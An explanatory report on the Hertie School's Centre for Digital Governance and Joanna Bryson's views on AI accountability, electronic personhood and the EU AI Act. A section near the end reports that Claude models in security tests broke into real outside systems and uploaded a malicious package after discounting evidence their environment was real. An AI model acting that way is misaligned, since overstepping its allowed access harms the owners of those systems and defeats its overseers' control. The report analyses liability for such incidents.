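# The Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance and its work on AI

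## What the Centre is and what it means by digital governance

The Centre for Digital Governance is a research centre at the Hertie School, a private graduate school of public policy in Berlin. Its researchers study how governments use digital technology, how the law should treat online platforms, and how artificial intelligence affects society. Four professors do most of the work at this small centre, and only one of them, Joanna Bryson, works mainly on AI governance.

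The non-profit Hertie Foundation set up the School in 2003 (the School's website now gives 2004) and still funds it. According to the School's annual report for 2024–25, *Hertie Highlights*, the foundation gave about €11 million towards a budget of €30.8 million, and researchers brought in another €6.5 million from outside funders. The School had 938 students in August 2025. It groups much of its research into six "Centres of Competence", which cover digital governance, fundamental rights, international security, sustainability, European affairs (the Jacques Delors Centre) and data science (the Data Science Lab).

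Sources differ a little on when the Centre began, mostly because it opened about a year before its public launch. According to the Hertie School's *New professorships for former IfW president Dennis Snower and security policy expert* (2019), a press release from 3 September, the Centre was opening that autumn under Gerhard Hammerschmid, Professor of Public and Financial Management. The Hertie School (2020) still called it "newly established" when Bryson arrived in February 2020, and the public launch, a panel on Europe's plans for platform law, followed on 12 October 2020. Bryson (2025) lists herself in her CV as a founding member, which is fair if the founding is counted as lasting a year. This report uses 2019 as the founding date, as the School itself does.

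Daniela Stockmann, Professor of Digital Governance, succeeded Hammerschmid as Director of the Centre in the academic year 2023/24, as the Hertie School (2023) announced at the end of August. She was still Director in April 2026, according to her Hertie School staff profile, *Prof. Daniela Stockmann, PhD*, and no later change is known. Hammerschmid's German-language profile still carried the old title in March 2026, but it is almost certainly out of date.

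### The definition

The Hertie School defines digital governance as the "formal and informal decision-making processes and power relationships" that determine the balance of power in digital transformations. This includes informal processes that no statute mentions, such as a minister's phone call to a platform, a technical standard that engineers agreed among themselves, or a caseworker's habit of accepting whatever the screen shows. The reference to power puts the focus on the people who end up able to decide, rather than on the technology.

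Regulation in the ordinary sense, meaning binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces, is only part of digital governance as the Centre defines it. The definition also covers a company's redesign of its recommendation algorithm, which changes what millions of people read without any action by a regulator.

The definition is nearly circular, since power relationships determine power balances, and so broad that it is hard to name a decision about digital technology that falls outside it. It also gives no way to tell a good balance of power from a bad one. The Centre's mission statement provides a standard by committing the Centre to promoting digitalisation "where appropriate to improve public well-being". The words "where appropriate" imply that some things may be better left undigitised. Hammerschmid made much the same point at the launch, saying that digital transformation "is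 not about making everything digital", according to the Hertie School's *How can Europe regulate the internet to ensure benefits for society*.

Digital governance partly overlaps with digital government and AI governance, and is easily confused with both. Digital government is the state's own use of technology, in its offices and in its services to the public. The Centre's page on the subject, *Digitalisation of government*, covers public management questions about the capacity a government needs to deliver services, coordinate between departments, regulate and analyse. AI governance covers the laws, standards and company practices that steer one family of technologies, whether the user is a ministry or a bank.

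Suppose, for example, that a city's benefits office buys a system from a private firm that scores applicants on how likely they are to qualify, and caseworkers see the score when they decide. Someone who studies digital government will ask whether the system shortens the queue, whether staff can use it, and whether it connects to the population register. A regulator will ask which legal duties apply and whether the firm and the office have met them. Someone who works on AI governance will ask about the training data, the error rates for different groups of applicants, and the quality of human review.

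Those questions are worth asking, but they leave out who wrote the tender and who picked the cut-off score. If the office keeps the vendor's default setting, a software company has in effect decided who gets a closer look, and perhaps who gets money. The contract determines whether the office can see test results or take its data to another supplier. A caseworker with ninety files may have the formal right to overrule the score but no time to do it. These are the informal processes and power relationships in the definition, and here they probably matter more to the applicant than the quality of the model.

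The definition covers something that the narrower terms leave out, as two changes to the example show. If the model were replaced with a fixed list of rules that officials wrote themselves, most of AI governance would no longer apply, because the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on AI systems, does not treat such a program as AI. The cut-off and the overworked caseworker would remain. If the office instead built the same model in-house, it would no longer depend on a vendor, but the applicant would notice no difference and the public-management questions would hardly change. The definition helps an investigator find out who holds power over the applicant, but it does not help determine who ought to answer for a wrong refusal, which is the question Bryson has spent much of her career on.

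### Who works on what

The Centre's research has three strands. The first is about how civil servants cope with digital change and how governments can use new technology to make better policy. The second is about regulating companies that provide digital services, especially social media. The third is about the effects of digitalisation on society, with a focus on AI. According to the Hertie School, all three draw on two academic traditions: public policy, which covers regulation, ethics and relations between government and business, and public management, which covers how to change government from within.

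Hammerschmid and Thurid Hustedt, Professor of Public Administration and Management, work mainly on the state. Hammerschmid's listed interests include public management reform and AI in government. Hustedt, who is also the School's Dean of Graduate Programmes, studies policy advice and the relation between politicians and officials. Stockmann, who came to the School from Leiden University in 2017, studies platforms. She works on both European platform rules and Chinese digital politics, a useful combination because it includes a country where the state controls online discussion far more tightly. In a recent article, she and T. Luo examine how citizens under authoritarian rule view censored political discussion.

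Bryson works mainly on society and AI. She holds degrees in psychology and artificial intelligence and a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and taught computer science at the University of Bath from 2002 to 2019. Her interests, as listed on the Hertie School's faculty list, range from transparency in AI regulation to the economic effects of digital technology and political polarisation, so the strands overlap.

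The Centre's strands are also unequally staffed. The staff list suggests that the AI strand depends heavily on one person, while the work on government and platforms has project funding and teams. The School's 2024–25 annual report fits this pattern, although one report is limited evidence. Its summary of the Centre's year highlighted a project on reforming the German state and two on platform law, none of them chiefly about AI.

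The Centre also has fellows, doctoral candidates and project researchers, whose ties to it are looser than the professors'. Luciana Cingolani, one of the five professors at the Centre in early 2020, is on the Hertie School's list of fellows for 2024–26, with the Centre still given as her affiliation. Leonard Baum, a doctoral candidate who used to be Bryson's research assistant, compares competition and industrial policy for the digital economy in the EU, China, the United States and India, according to the University of Hong Kong's profile *Leonard Baum*. Other researchers are paid from fixed-term project money. The Hertie School's *Postdoctoral researcher shaping digital culture public administration*, a job advertisement, offered a three-year post "associated with" the Centre, alongside Hustedt and Hammerschmid. The Centre's size therefore depends a good deal on which grants are running.

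The Data Science Lab is a separate Centre of Competence with its own director, Simon Munzert, though the two are easy to confuse. Bryson is an affiliate of the Lab, and Munzert also studies questions that fit the Centre's definition of digital governance. In a study of more than 2,500 people in Germany and the United States, he and his colleagues found that participants supported moderating severe hate speech online but were more reluctant to fine or imprison those who post it. Participants also judged hate speech more leniently when it came from their own political side. The Lab and the Centre seem to differ more in method than in subject, with the Lab using experiments and machine learning and the Centre studying institutions.

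The School awards the degrees, and the Centre's professors teach in the School's programmes, which include a Master of Data Science for Public Policy with 83 students in 2025. The most visible practical training in AI that year came from the Lab, which ran a three-day hackathon for 70 students from 20 European universities, with workshops on AI and applied data science. The Centre contributes more on governance, through doctoral research and an open seminar.

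That seminar, the Digital Governance Research Colloquium, suggests how broadly the Centre interprets its subject. The spring 2026 programme, which Alves Lima Da Silva (2026) circulated to internet researchers in *Invitation*, included Jacob Shapiro of Princeton on measuring the online information environment, Erik van der Marel on digital trade and Noella Edelmann on designing services together with citizens. Merijn Bruijnes of Utrecht discussed appropriate reliance on AI in the public sector, where caseworkers who trust a score too much let errors through, but if they trust it too little the office has wasted its money. Iza Ding of Northwestern spoke on right-wing environmentalism, which is hard to fit under even a very wide definition of digital governance.

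### The European laws in question

Much of what the Centre's researchers write is about EU law, particularly three regulations, one of which the EU has since amended.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets duties according to the risk of a use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. The next tier covers high-risk systems, which can affect health, safety or fundamental rights in settings like hiring, policing and public benefits, or as parts of regulated products such as toys and machinery. The benefits office's scoring system would be in this tier. Its vendor would have to manage risks, check the quality of the data, document the design, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. For most uses of this kind, the vendor also carries out the conformity assessment, without an outside inspector. The office would have to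 assign competent staff to oversee the system, assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use, and tell applicants that it plays a part in decisions about them. Lighter rules require chatbots to be recognisable as machines and deepfakes to be labelled. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, have separate duties on documentation and copyright, and those with the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks.

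The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle content. National and other EU laws define what is illegal, while the DSA sets the procedures platforms must follow. Platforms must let users report illegal material, give reasons when they remove a post and offer a way to complain. They may not use profiling to target advertising at children. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties. They must assess each year the systemic risks their services create, such as risks to elections or minors, and act on what they find. They must also pay for an independent audit and give vetted researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

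The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is about competition. It applies to a few companies, including Alphabet, Apple and Meta, that the Commission has named as gatekeepers because businesses can hardly reach their customers without them. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above its rivals' or combine personal data from different services without consent. It must let users remove pre-installed apps and, if it runs a big messaging service, let competitors connect to it. These duties apply from the start, whereas ordinary competition law requires the authority to prove harm in each case, often years afterwards. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences.

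The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. *The National Law Review* reported that month, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including the benefits office's, and the later one is for AI inside regulated products. The amendment also banned apps that generate fake nude images of real people, with effect from 2 December 2026.

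There was a decent case for waiting, since companies can hardly comply with standards that do not exist yet, but the Jacques Delors Centre, also at the Hertie School, was among those that objected. Its paper *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), written while negotiations were still under way, argues that the Commission counted what companies would save but never estimated how the delay might harm the people the rules protect. The draft would also have spared firms from registering systems that they themselves judged exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission estimated that this would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year across the EU, but did not estimate the loss of public oversight.

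## Joanna Bryson on who answers for what AI does

Suppose the benefits office's scoring system marks down an applicant who qualifies, and a caseworker refuses the claim. Bryson would look for someone to answer for it at the vendor and in the office, and would leave the software out of it. Her argument has changed little since her first paper on the subject in 1998, and it goes like this:

1. An AI system is an artefact, which people decide to build and whose workings they choose.
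2. Courts and regulators can hold whoever makes, sells or runs an artefact to account for the harm it does.
3. Nobody can hold the machine itself to account in the way that works on people.
4. Responsibility therefore stays with people and companies.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued at length for the artefact premise, that people design, own and operate robots and determine a robot's goals either directly or by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. This is hard to dispute as a claim about where robots come from, but it relies heavily on the indirect route. The developer of a modern language model chooses the data, the training method and the tests, but writes almost none of the behaviour by hand and often learns what the model does by trying it out. The premise shows that somebody caused the behaviour, but not that anybody controlled it.

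Bryson's reason for not holding the machine itself responsible is psychological. In Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), an interview from September 2023, she pointed out that penalties work on humans and other social animals because they dread isolation and loss of standing. A developer can get a robot to produce the sentence "I don't like to be alone", but solitary confinement would not hurt it. An authority can order a company to retrain or withdraw a model. That protects the public, but it deters only the company, which loses money.

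The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a learning machine can behave in ways its maker could not have predicted. Blaming the maker then seems unfair, and there is nobody else to blame. Bryson replies that a company that cannot tell whether its product's outputs are acceptable should not deliver the product, according to InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, a May 2026 report on her keynote at a software conference in Copenhagen. Her reply seems right for compensation, since a firm that sells something unpredictable has chosen to take the risk. It is less convincing for moral blame, which usually depends on what someone could have foreseen.

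### Trust, transparency and audits

Bryson's *AI & Global Governance: No One Should Trust AI* (2018), an essay for the United Nations University, defines trust narrowly, as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Software is not a peer, so by this definition nobody can trust it. Bryson's more useful claim is that nobody should need to. The caseworker should know how often the score is wrong, and the applicant should know whom to complain to or sue.

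For Bryson, accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for the damage an AI system causes. Transparency is only a means to that end, a way for others to see whether the developer followed good practice. A company could publish every number inside a neural network and still leave an applicant with nobody to complain to.

This is why she thinks process audits are enough. Auditors need records, but they do not need to know what each artificial neuron does, just as a bank's auditors do not need to scan the traders' brains. Bryson's list of records in the 2018 essay includes who changed the code, when and why; which software and data libraries went into the system; how the developer tested it before release; and how it was monitored afterwards. At the benefits office's vendor, an auditor might ask which groups of applicants the tests covered and who decided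 that the error rate was low enough. If nobody can answer, that is enough reason to hold the vendor liable.

Her 2018 example of this working was the driverless car. She wrote that after every fatal crash, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did, and the companies were held to account. The crash in Tempe, Arizona, that March fits her account poorly. Bryson was right that logs could explain a crash, but US investigators took about two months to publish their first findings on what Uber's test car had perceived. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. They charged the safety driver, who had the least say over the car's design and pleaded guilty in 2023.

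Process audits also depend on somebody knowing what good practice is. Bryson's 2018 rule would make developers liable unless they could prove due diligence. A firm that ran every recommended test but shipped a fault that none of them covered would then pass the audit and owe the victim nothing.

Bryson also bases her model for dividing liability on the car industry. InfoQ quotes her as explaining that if a car has a design defect, the customer can sue the manufacturer, even if the fault began with a supplier. The manufacturer has to investigate, and may recover the money from the supplier if the contract allows it and the supplier is solvent. A company that builds someone else's AI into its product should therefore have a contract that lets it recover damages from the AI's supplier. Bryson does not want to license programmers like doctors or make them personally liable. A programmer who sees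 something wrong may have a moral duty to report it, but the legal obligations belong to the whole company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, supports her position by treating software as a product.

The arrangement is good for victims, who need to find only one defendant. It works less well when the operator is the state, as in her other example. An early draft of the AI Act, as Bryson recalls it, would have banned face recognition except in cases of terrorism or kidnapping. But kidnappings happen every day, mostly because a parent disagrees with a custody decision, so the cameras would always be on. One could limit them to recognising people who have opted in or whom a judge has added to the list, such as a missing child. Bryson asks how anyone would know that the cameras recognised only those people, and how hard it would be to take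 over the network for another purpose. A process audit before release cannot answer these questions, because the abuse would happen later and the authority that commissioned the system might commit it. Answering them would take continuing checks by someone independent of the police.

### Should the law recognise electronic persons?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", who would have to compensate for any damage they caused. Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, replied that year in *Of, for, and by the people*. In a blog post, *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, Bryson (2018) gives Diamantis and Grant most of the credit and suggests that the article may in the long run matter more than her better-known work on bias.

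A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law. Legal systems grant this status when it is useful, for instance to companies and, in New Zealand, to a river. Bryson and her two co-authors accept that a parliament could grant it to a robot, and ask whether this would benefit the people already living under the law. They expect that owners would give risky work to robot persons so that victims could sue only the robots. A robot with no owner would be worse still, because even if the law made its creator endow it with money, a court would have no way to penalise it once the money ran out.

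They cite the International Tin Council as a cautionary tale. A group of states set up the Council and used it to try to corner the tin market. It borrowed heavily, the price collapsed, and the creditors could not collect from either the Council or the states behind it. Bryson wrote a year later that an AI legal person would be "the ultimate shell company".

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, had already argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that a person could found a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that a program makes the decisions, and then leave. The program would have most of the practical powers of a legal person, although no parliament had voted to grant them. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this. If Bayern is right, Bryson's warning about shell companies becomes more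 urgent, and lawmakers would need to change company law as well as refuse to create electronic persons.

Legislators have mostly agreed with her. The European Parliament said in October 2020 that AI systems should not have legal personality, and Idaho and Utah have ruled it out by statute.

### Machines that could be wronged

Bryson also argues that people should not build machines that are moral patients, though they perhaps could. A moral patient is a being whose interests others must consider for its own sake, such as a dog. Bryson (2015) argued in *Clones should not be slaves* that people will own whatever they manufacture, so manufacturing moral patients would mean owning them.

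In the title of her 2010 chapter, Bryson used "slaves" to mean "servants you own". She argued that nobody should build a servant that could be wronged, but readers often took the title to mean the opposite. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she says she regrets the word because nothing will break its association with enslaved people. The chapter places the duties on builders, who should back up a robot's memory off-site, mass-produce its body and avoid making it look human, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018) adds that no discovery about machines will settle their moral status. Bryson argues that societies have to decide it themselves, because they make their ethics as well as their machines, and that they should choose not to build anything to which they would have obligations.

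David Gunkel, a philosopher who has edited two collections on machine morality with Bryson, disagrees with her. In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, he names her among the researchers who have "something of an allergic reaction" to the idea of robot rights. His book *Robot Rights* (2018) challenges the premise that people are obliged not to build things toward which they would feel obligations. Gunkel thinks designers and users are unlikely to show the restraint this requires, because people already respond socially to machines. He also holds that a thing's moral status arises from how people relate to it, which no designer can fix in advance.

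In 2010, Bryson answered that some people talk to their plants and doorknobs, but their neighbours know that doorknobs do not understand. That answer is weaker now that chatbots can reply. In the Carnegie Council interview, she compared AI to fiction instead. She said people fall in love with characters they know are invented, and could enjoy a chatbot in the same way if they understood that it was an extension of a company.

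Gunkel's practical point seems right, but people's attachment to a machine does not show that it has interests, and Bryson can fairly ask who profits from the attachment. Her own position has a different gap. If a company built a moral patient anyway, perhaps without realising it, the company would have done wrong, but a rule against building such machines would not help anyone decide how to treat the one that now exists. The philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred to err on the side of caution. Bryson objects that caution takes up money and attention that people need, and lets companies shift blame onto their products.

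### What the 2017 bias paper found

Bryson's most famous paper traces machines' prejudices to ordinary human writing. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They used GloVe, a ready-made set with 300 numbers for each word, which its creators had computed from 840 billion words and other pieces of text from the web.

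The method imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Software has no reaction time, so the team measured how closely the lists of numbers for two words point in the same direction, using the cosine of the angle between them. Call the flower words X, the insect words Y, the pleasant words A and the unpleasant words B. The association of any one word w is

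s(w) = (average cosine between w and the words in A) − (average cosine between w and the words in B)

and the effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A large positive d means flowers sit much closer to the pleasant words than insects do. It was 1.50 for the embeddings and 1.35 for 32 human participants. For European American names compared with African American names, using the same pleasant and unpleasant words, d was 1.41 for the embeddings and 1.17 in the human study. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large, but the team warned against comparing its figures directly with the human ones because the "subjects" in its own tests were words. In a related test on 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that job in the United States.

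In the keynote that InfoQ reported, Bryson concluded from this that human implicit bias and AI bias are the same, and that generative AI produces a kind of transcription of what people have written. The abstract of her September 2026 Max Planck Law talk, *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty*, describes AI as expressing "capital and existing human culture, not personality".

The paper supports only part of that. It showed that the associations match, but not that people acquire them in the same way, and it tested a far simpler technology than a chatbot. After a chatbot has learned from the web, companies also train it further to make some answers more likely and others less, so its output reflects the company's choices as well as the culture. "Transcription" is therefore a poor description, but this further training strengthens her case for holding the company responsible.

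### General intelligence and catastrophic risk

Bryson's view of AI as recycled culture also informed her doubts about artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most mental work. She said in the 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council that those who expect to find a whole human in a language model forget that humans also have bodies and motives. She also said that such models average what people have written, reach roughly the 80th percentile of human performance, and would discover little new by mining existing text. The prediction about discovery was wrong, because by late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to settle for decades.

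She was dismissive of fears that AI would cause human extinction. People who worked with Elon Musk had told her that he really was afraid of AI, but she said she did not know why. She suspected that some others were trying to distract regulators, and wondered whether companies had timed the release of generative AI to disrupt the negotiations on the AI Act, though she acknowledged that this might be paranoid. She does take seriously the risk of people using AI to cause large-scale harm. Her CV lists *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), which she wrote with 25 others, including Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

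Her views on slowing AI down are less clear. In 2023 she co-signed an opinion article, *From Fear to Action*, and wrote another with David Backovsky, *Going Nuclear?*, on what AI governance could learn from nuclear governance. In the interview that September she defended the nuclear comparison because people engineer both reactors and AI. She did not want a body modelled on the UN's climate panel because she feared it would produce reports for decades while politicians did nothing. This is an argument for binding rules, which could be adopted with or without a slowdown.

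Most people who worry about extinction also do not think the risk depends on AI being human-like. They fear a capable system that pursues a goal nobody intended, and such a system needs neither a body nor a dread of being alone. Bryson's own premise about penalties should add to the worry, because if nothing deters the machine, safety depends on what people do before they let it act.

### When an agent attacks the wrong network

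In 2026 some AI agents acted outside their instructions. Anthropic reported four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. This report applies Bryson's argument to these incidents, which she has not done in her published work.

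Her argument about who should answer holds up well. Anthropic built the models and has money and a reputation to lose. If the law had made Claude an electronic person, the owners of the systems it broke into would have had a claim against a defendant with no money. It would also be odd to excuse the company because the model ignored the evidence, since the company had trained the model and told it that nothing was real.

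Process audits do less well. An auditor could have asked who checked that the test network was sealed off, and a good answer would probably have prevented the break-ins. But to find the recklessness, someone had to study how the model behaved when the evidence contradicted its instructions, and an auditor would have asked for such a test only after somebody had thought of the problem. Bryson's 2018 claim that one can know how likely a system is to perform "the task assigned, and only that task" was too confident for agents like these.

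Her car-industry model would need some changes too. The owner of a hacked system has no contract with anyone involved, and a company could not claim under the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons. The victim would have to rely on national negligence law or on rules against computer intrusion, many of which depend on what somebody intended or should have foreseen. In the Anthropic cases, a developer at least came forward. If an anonymous user had run a freely downloadable model on a rented server, the victim might find nobody to sue except the model's original developer, who may not have known about the attack or been able to stop it.

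## Joanna Bryson on the EU AI Act

Bryson wants the law to hold companies and public bodies responsible for the AI they build or use. The AI Act does this only for systems that meet its definition of AI. Legislators argued about the wording of that definition from the Commission's first draft in April 2021 until the end of 2023, and Bryson took part in the debate.

### What counts as AI

The draft counted software as AI if it used a technique from an annexed list and produced outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had set. Besides machine learning, the list included logic-based systems and statistical methods, which cover a lot of ordinary software. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, called the definition "so sweeping" that it would create significant costs, and asked for a narrower one. Some member states also wanted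 a narrower definition.

Bryson answered in a *Wired* essay, *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*, on 2 March 2022. According to the Hertie School's summary, she objected to limiting the Act to either "complex" machine learning or reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent, because some systems might then escape oversight. She wrote the essay in anger after a 90-minute phone call with a German official who insisted that machine learning was different from regular computer science. She describes the call in *From Definition to Regulation*, her chapter in Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025). She writes that the official's point was true but irrelevant. Someone refused a loan should get enough of an explanation to check that the bank respected their rights, even if its system was "put together using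 clockwork and hamsters".

In the essay, Bryson also warned that too broad a definition might miss important uses of AI and push companies and governments "to use the second-best system. Or third." This seems to conflict with the School's summary, in which she recommends a simple, broad definition. She was most likely worried about incentives. If the law attaches duties to particular techniques, a company has a reason to pick a different technique, even a worse one. Bryson made that argument the same month in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (Haataja and Bryson, 2022), written with Meeri Haataja, who runs Saidot, a Finnish company that helps organisations manage their AI. They wanted legislators to treat the list of techniques as a set of examples, so that the Act would cover any automated system with similar outcomes. By 2025 Bryson remembered the message of her essay as "just make the definition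 general", without the warning.

The final Act dropped the list and adopted a definition that closely follows the OECD's of November 2023. The definition covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to a recital, it should not cover systems that only carry out rules people have written. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude basic data processing, such as ordinary spreadsheets, and some simple forecasting and optimisation methods. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the definition.

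Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a spreadsheet. It gives 10 points for a degree and 3 for each year of experience, and subtracts 8 for a career gap of more than a year. Anna has a degree, five years' experience and a gap, so she scores 17. Ben has a degree, three years' experience and no gap, so he scores 19. The employer interviews everyone with at least 18 points. Anna doesn't get an interview because of the rule about gaps, which will tend to count against people who stopped work to raise children.

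The spreadsheet is not AI under the narrow definition, because nobody would call adding up points complex or intelligent. Under Haataja and Bryson's broad definition, it is AI, because it automatically produces the same kind of ranking as a machine-learning system, and its use in hiring would make it high-risk. Under the final definition, it is not AI, because people wrote every rule and the spreadsheet infers nothing. Anna can still rely on equality and data protection law, but the AI Act does not oblige the employer to document the rule, oversee the ranking or tell her about it.

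If the employer instead had software work out the points from records of past hires, the tool would probably be AI, and high-risk, although the guidelines leave some doubt about simple regression methods. Even if the software arrived at the same points and Anna lost her interview for the same reason, the employer would then have duties under the Act. That is a good argument for Bryson's view that the use should matter more than the technique. Anna cannot open the spreadsheet that contains the fixed rule, so the fact that others can read it there seems a weak reason to regulate it less.

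The final definition also gives employers a reason to prefer fixed rules. Bryson might welcome this, since InfoQ reports that she told an audience in Copenhagen that the law should favour the simplest AI that does the job. She might also see fixed rules as the second-best system she warned about.

### What compliance would cost

The most quoted estimate of the Act's cost came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* gave this figure and said that a small or mid-sized firm using one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. In August 2021, Haataja and Bryson disputed the estimate in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* and called the think tank "a high-profile US lobbyist". They pointed out that it had overlooked the difference between the Commission's own impact assessment and a supporting study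 by outside researchers, which included some categories of cost that the Commission had deliberately left out.

The Brussels think tank CEPS, which led the supporting study, published its own rebuttal, *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a month later. It said that Mueller had probably applied a 17% compliance cost to all investment in AI. CEPS had meant the 17% only for high-risk systems, which it assumed to be a tenth of the total, and only for firms that did none of the required work already. Counting only high-risk systems brings €31 billion down to about €3 billion. The €400,000 was probably the sum of €330,000, CEPS's upper estimate for setting up a quality management system from nothing, and €71,400 for a year's maintenance. CEPS was defending its own work, and Bryson had sat on one of its advisory boards until that February, but the arithmetic is convincing. CEPS also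 conceded that these were real costs for small firms.

The Commission's figures were much lower. For a typical project of €170,000, it expected the provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance, or about 4%, and another €3,000 to €7,500 if the system needed an outside assessment. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Haataja and Bryson found most of this reasonable. The oversight estimate looks too low for a benefits office, where it would pay for perhaps six weeks of one caseworker's time.

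Bryson's memory of the dispute is less reliable than the documents. In her 2025 chapter, she recalls the think tank claiming about €2 million per company per year and Haataja finding €80,000 to €200,000. The first figure is five times the total the think tank published for a smaller firm. Both women also had a stake in the subject, since Haataja's company stands to gain from demand for compliance tools and Bryson joined its advisory board in 2022.

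### Eight proposed changes

Haataja and Bryson published *Reflections* in what Bryson calls "basically a newsletter", because peer review would have been too slow to help legislators. They spent more than half of it defending the draft. They were less concerned about its faults than about people who wanted to use those faults to tear it down. Their eight proposals had mixed success:

| What Haataja and Bryson proposed | What the 2024 Act does |
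|---|---|
| State that all software is a product under product law | Builds on EU product-safety law; the separate Product Liability Directive names software as a product |
| Define AI by its uses and outcomes | Drops the list of techniques, but requires inference |
| Connect the Act to data protection law | Confirms that data protection law applies, and makes providers declare that they comply with it |
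| Make sure public authorities face fines | Lets each member state decide how far to fine its own authorities |
| Either ban live face recognition by police or regulate it openly | Bans it, with exceptions for kidnappings, terrorism and other serious crimes |
| Ask for documented effort instead of perfect data | Requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| Do more for small firms, and clarify how duties grow with a product | Offers small firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines |
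| Involve the people a system affects | Creates an advisory forum, but does not oblige companies to consult those people |

The proposal on fines is important because many high-risk systems are in the public sector. If a member state exempts its authorities from fines, only the vendor, not the benefits office, risks a fine, even though only the office can give caseworkers enough time to check the scores.

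Haataja and Bryson defended the draft Act's lack of a complaints procedure for individuals, arguing that ordinary people have neither the information nor the skill to evaluate an AI system. They expected companies to open feedback channels and the EU to pass a law on civil liability for AI. Parliament rejected their advice on this point, and was right to, because an applicant can report that an office wrongly refused a claim without understanding the model involved. The final Act lets anyone complain to a national authority and gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions.

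The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. The Product Liability Directive fills only some of these gaps. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate someone for a benefit they should have received.

In 2023 the pair reviewed Parliament's version in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation: Should We Call It Progress?* Bryson recalls that this version met almost all their earlier requests. They objected to some expensive additions, such as human rights assessments in hiring and sustainability duties, which they thought had little to do with AI in particular. They also wanted the required effort to rise gradually with risk rather than in fixed levels. The fixed levels stayed, apparently because companies prefer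 to know which rules apply to them.

### An Act about good software practice

In January 2024, when some governments were still hesitating over the final text of the AI Act, Bryson published an early version of her *Weizenbaum Journal* article, *Human Experience and AI Regulation*. Bryson (2024) describes the Act as "almost an afterthought" to the EU's laws on data and platforms. She sometimes suspects that the Commission designed it as a decoy to draw lobbyists away from the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

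Bryson credits the Act with confirming that digital products are products, banning uses that conflict with fundamental rights, and requiring all AI to be identifiable as AI. She overstates the last point, because the duty applies mainly to systems that interact directly with people and to AI-generated content. Spam filters, for example, don't have to be identified as AI.

The product argument matters most to her. Under product law a company must follow its industry's best practice, so the legal standard rises as the industry improves, without new legislation. A firm that finds a better way to test its models can publish it, and competitors then have to keep up. This could work well where firms compete on safety. But where a few companies dominate an industry, they may set a standard that suits them, and Haataja and Bryson warned that big firms can use standards to keep rivals out.

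In her 2025 chapter, Bryson calls the Act "beautifully boring" because she thinks it mostly applies ordinary product law to software. At the Copenhagen conference she said that anyone building a system that could alter people's lives had "better do decent DevOps", meaning the routine work of testing, releasing and monitoring software. Haataja and Bryson wanted the records for regulators to come from the code history and test results that developers already use. They did not want companies to prepare a separate version, as Volkswagen in effect did when it programmed its cars to pass emissions tests. In the summary of *From Definition to Regulation* on her website, Bryson (2025) calls the Act "a rock-solid piece of legislation".

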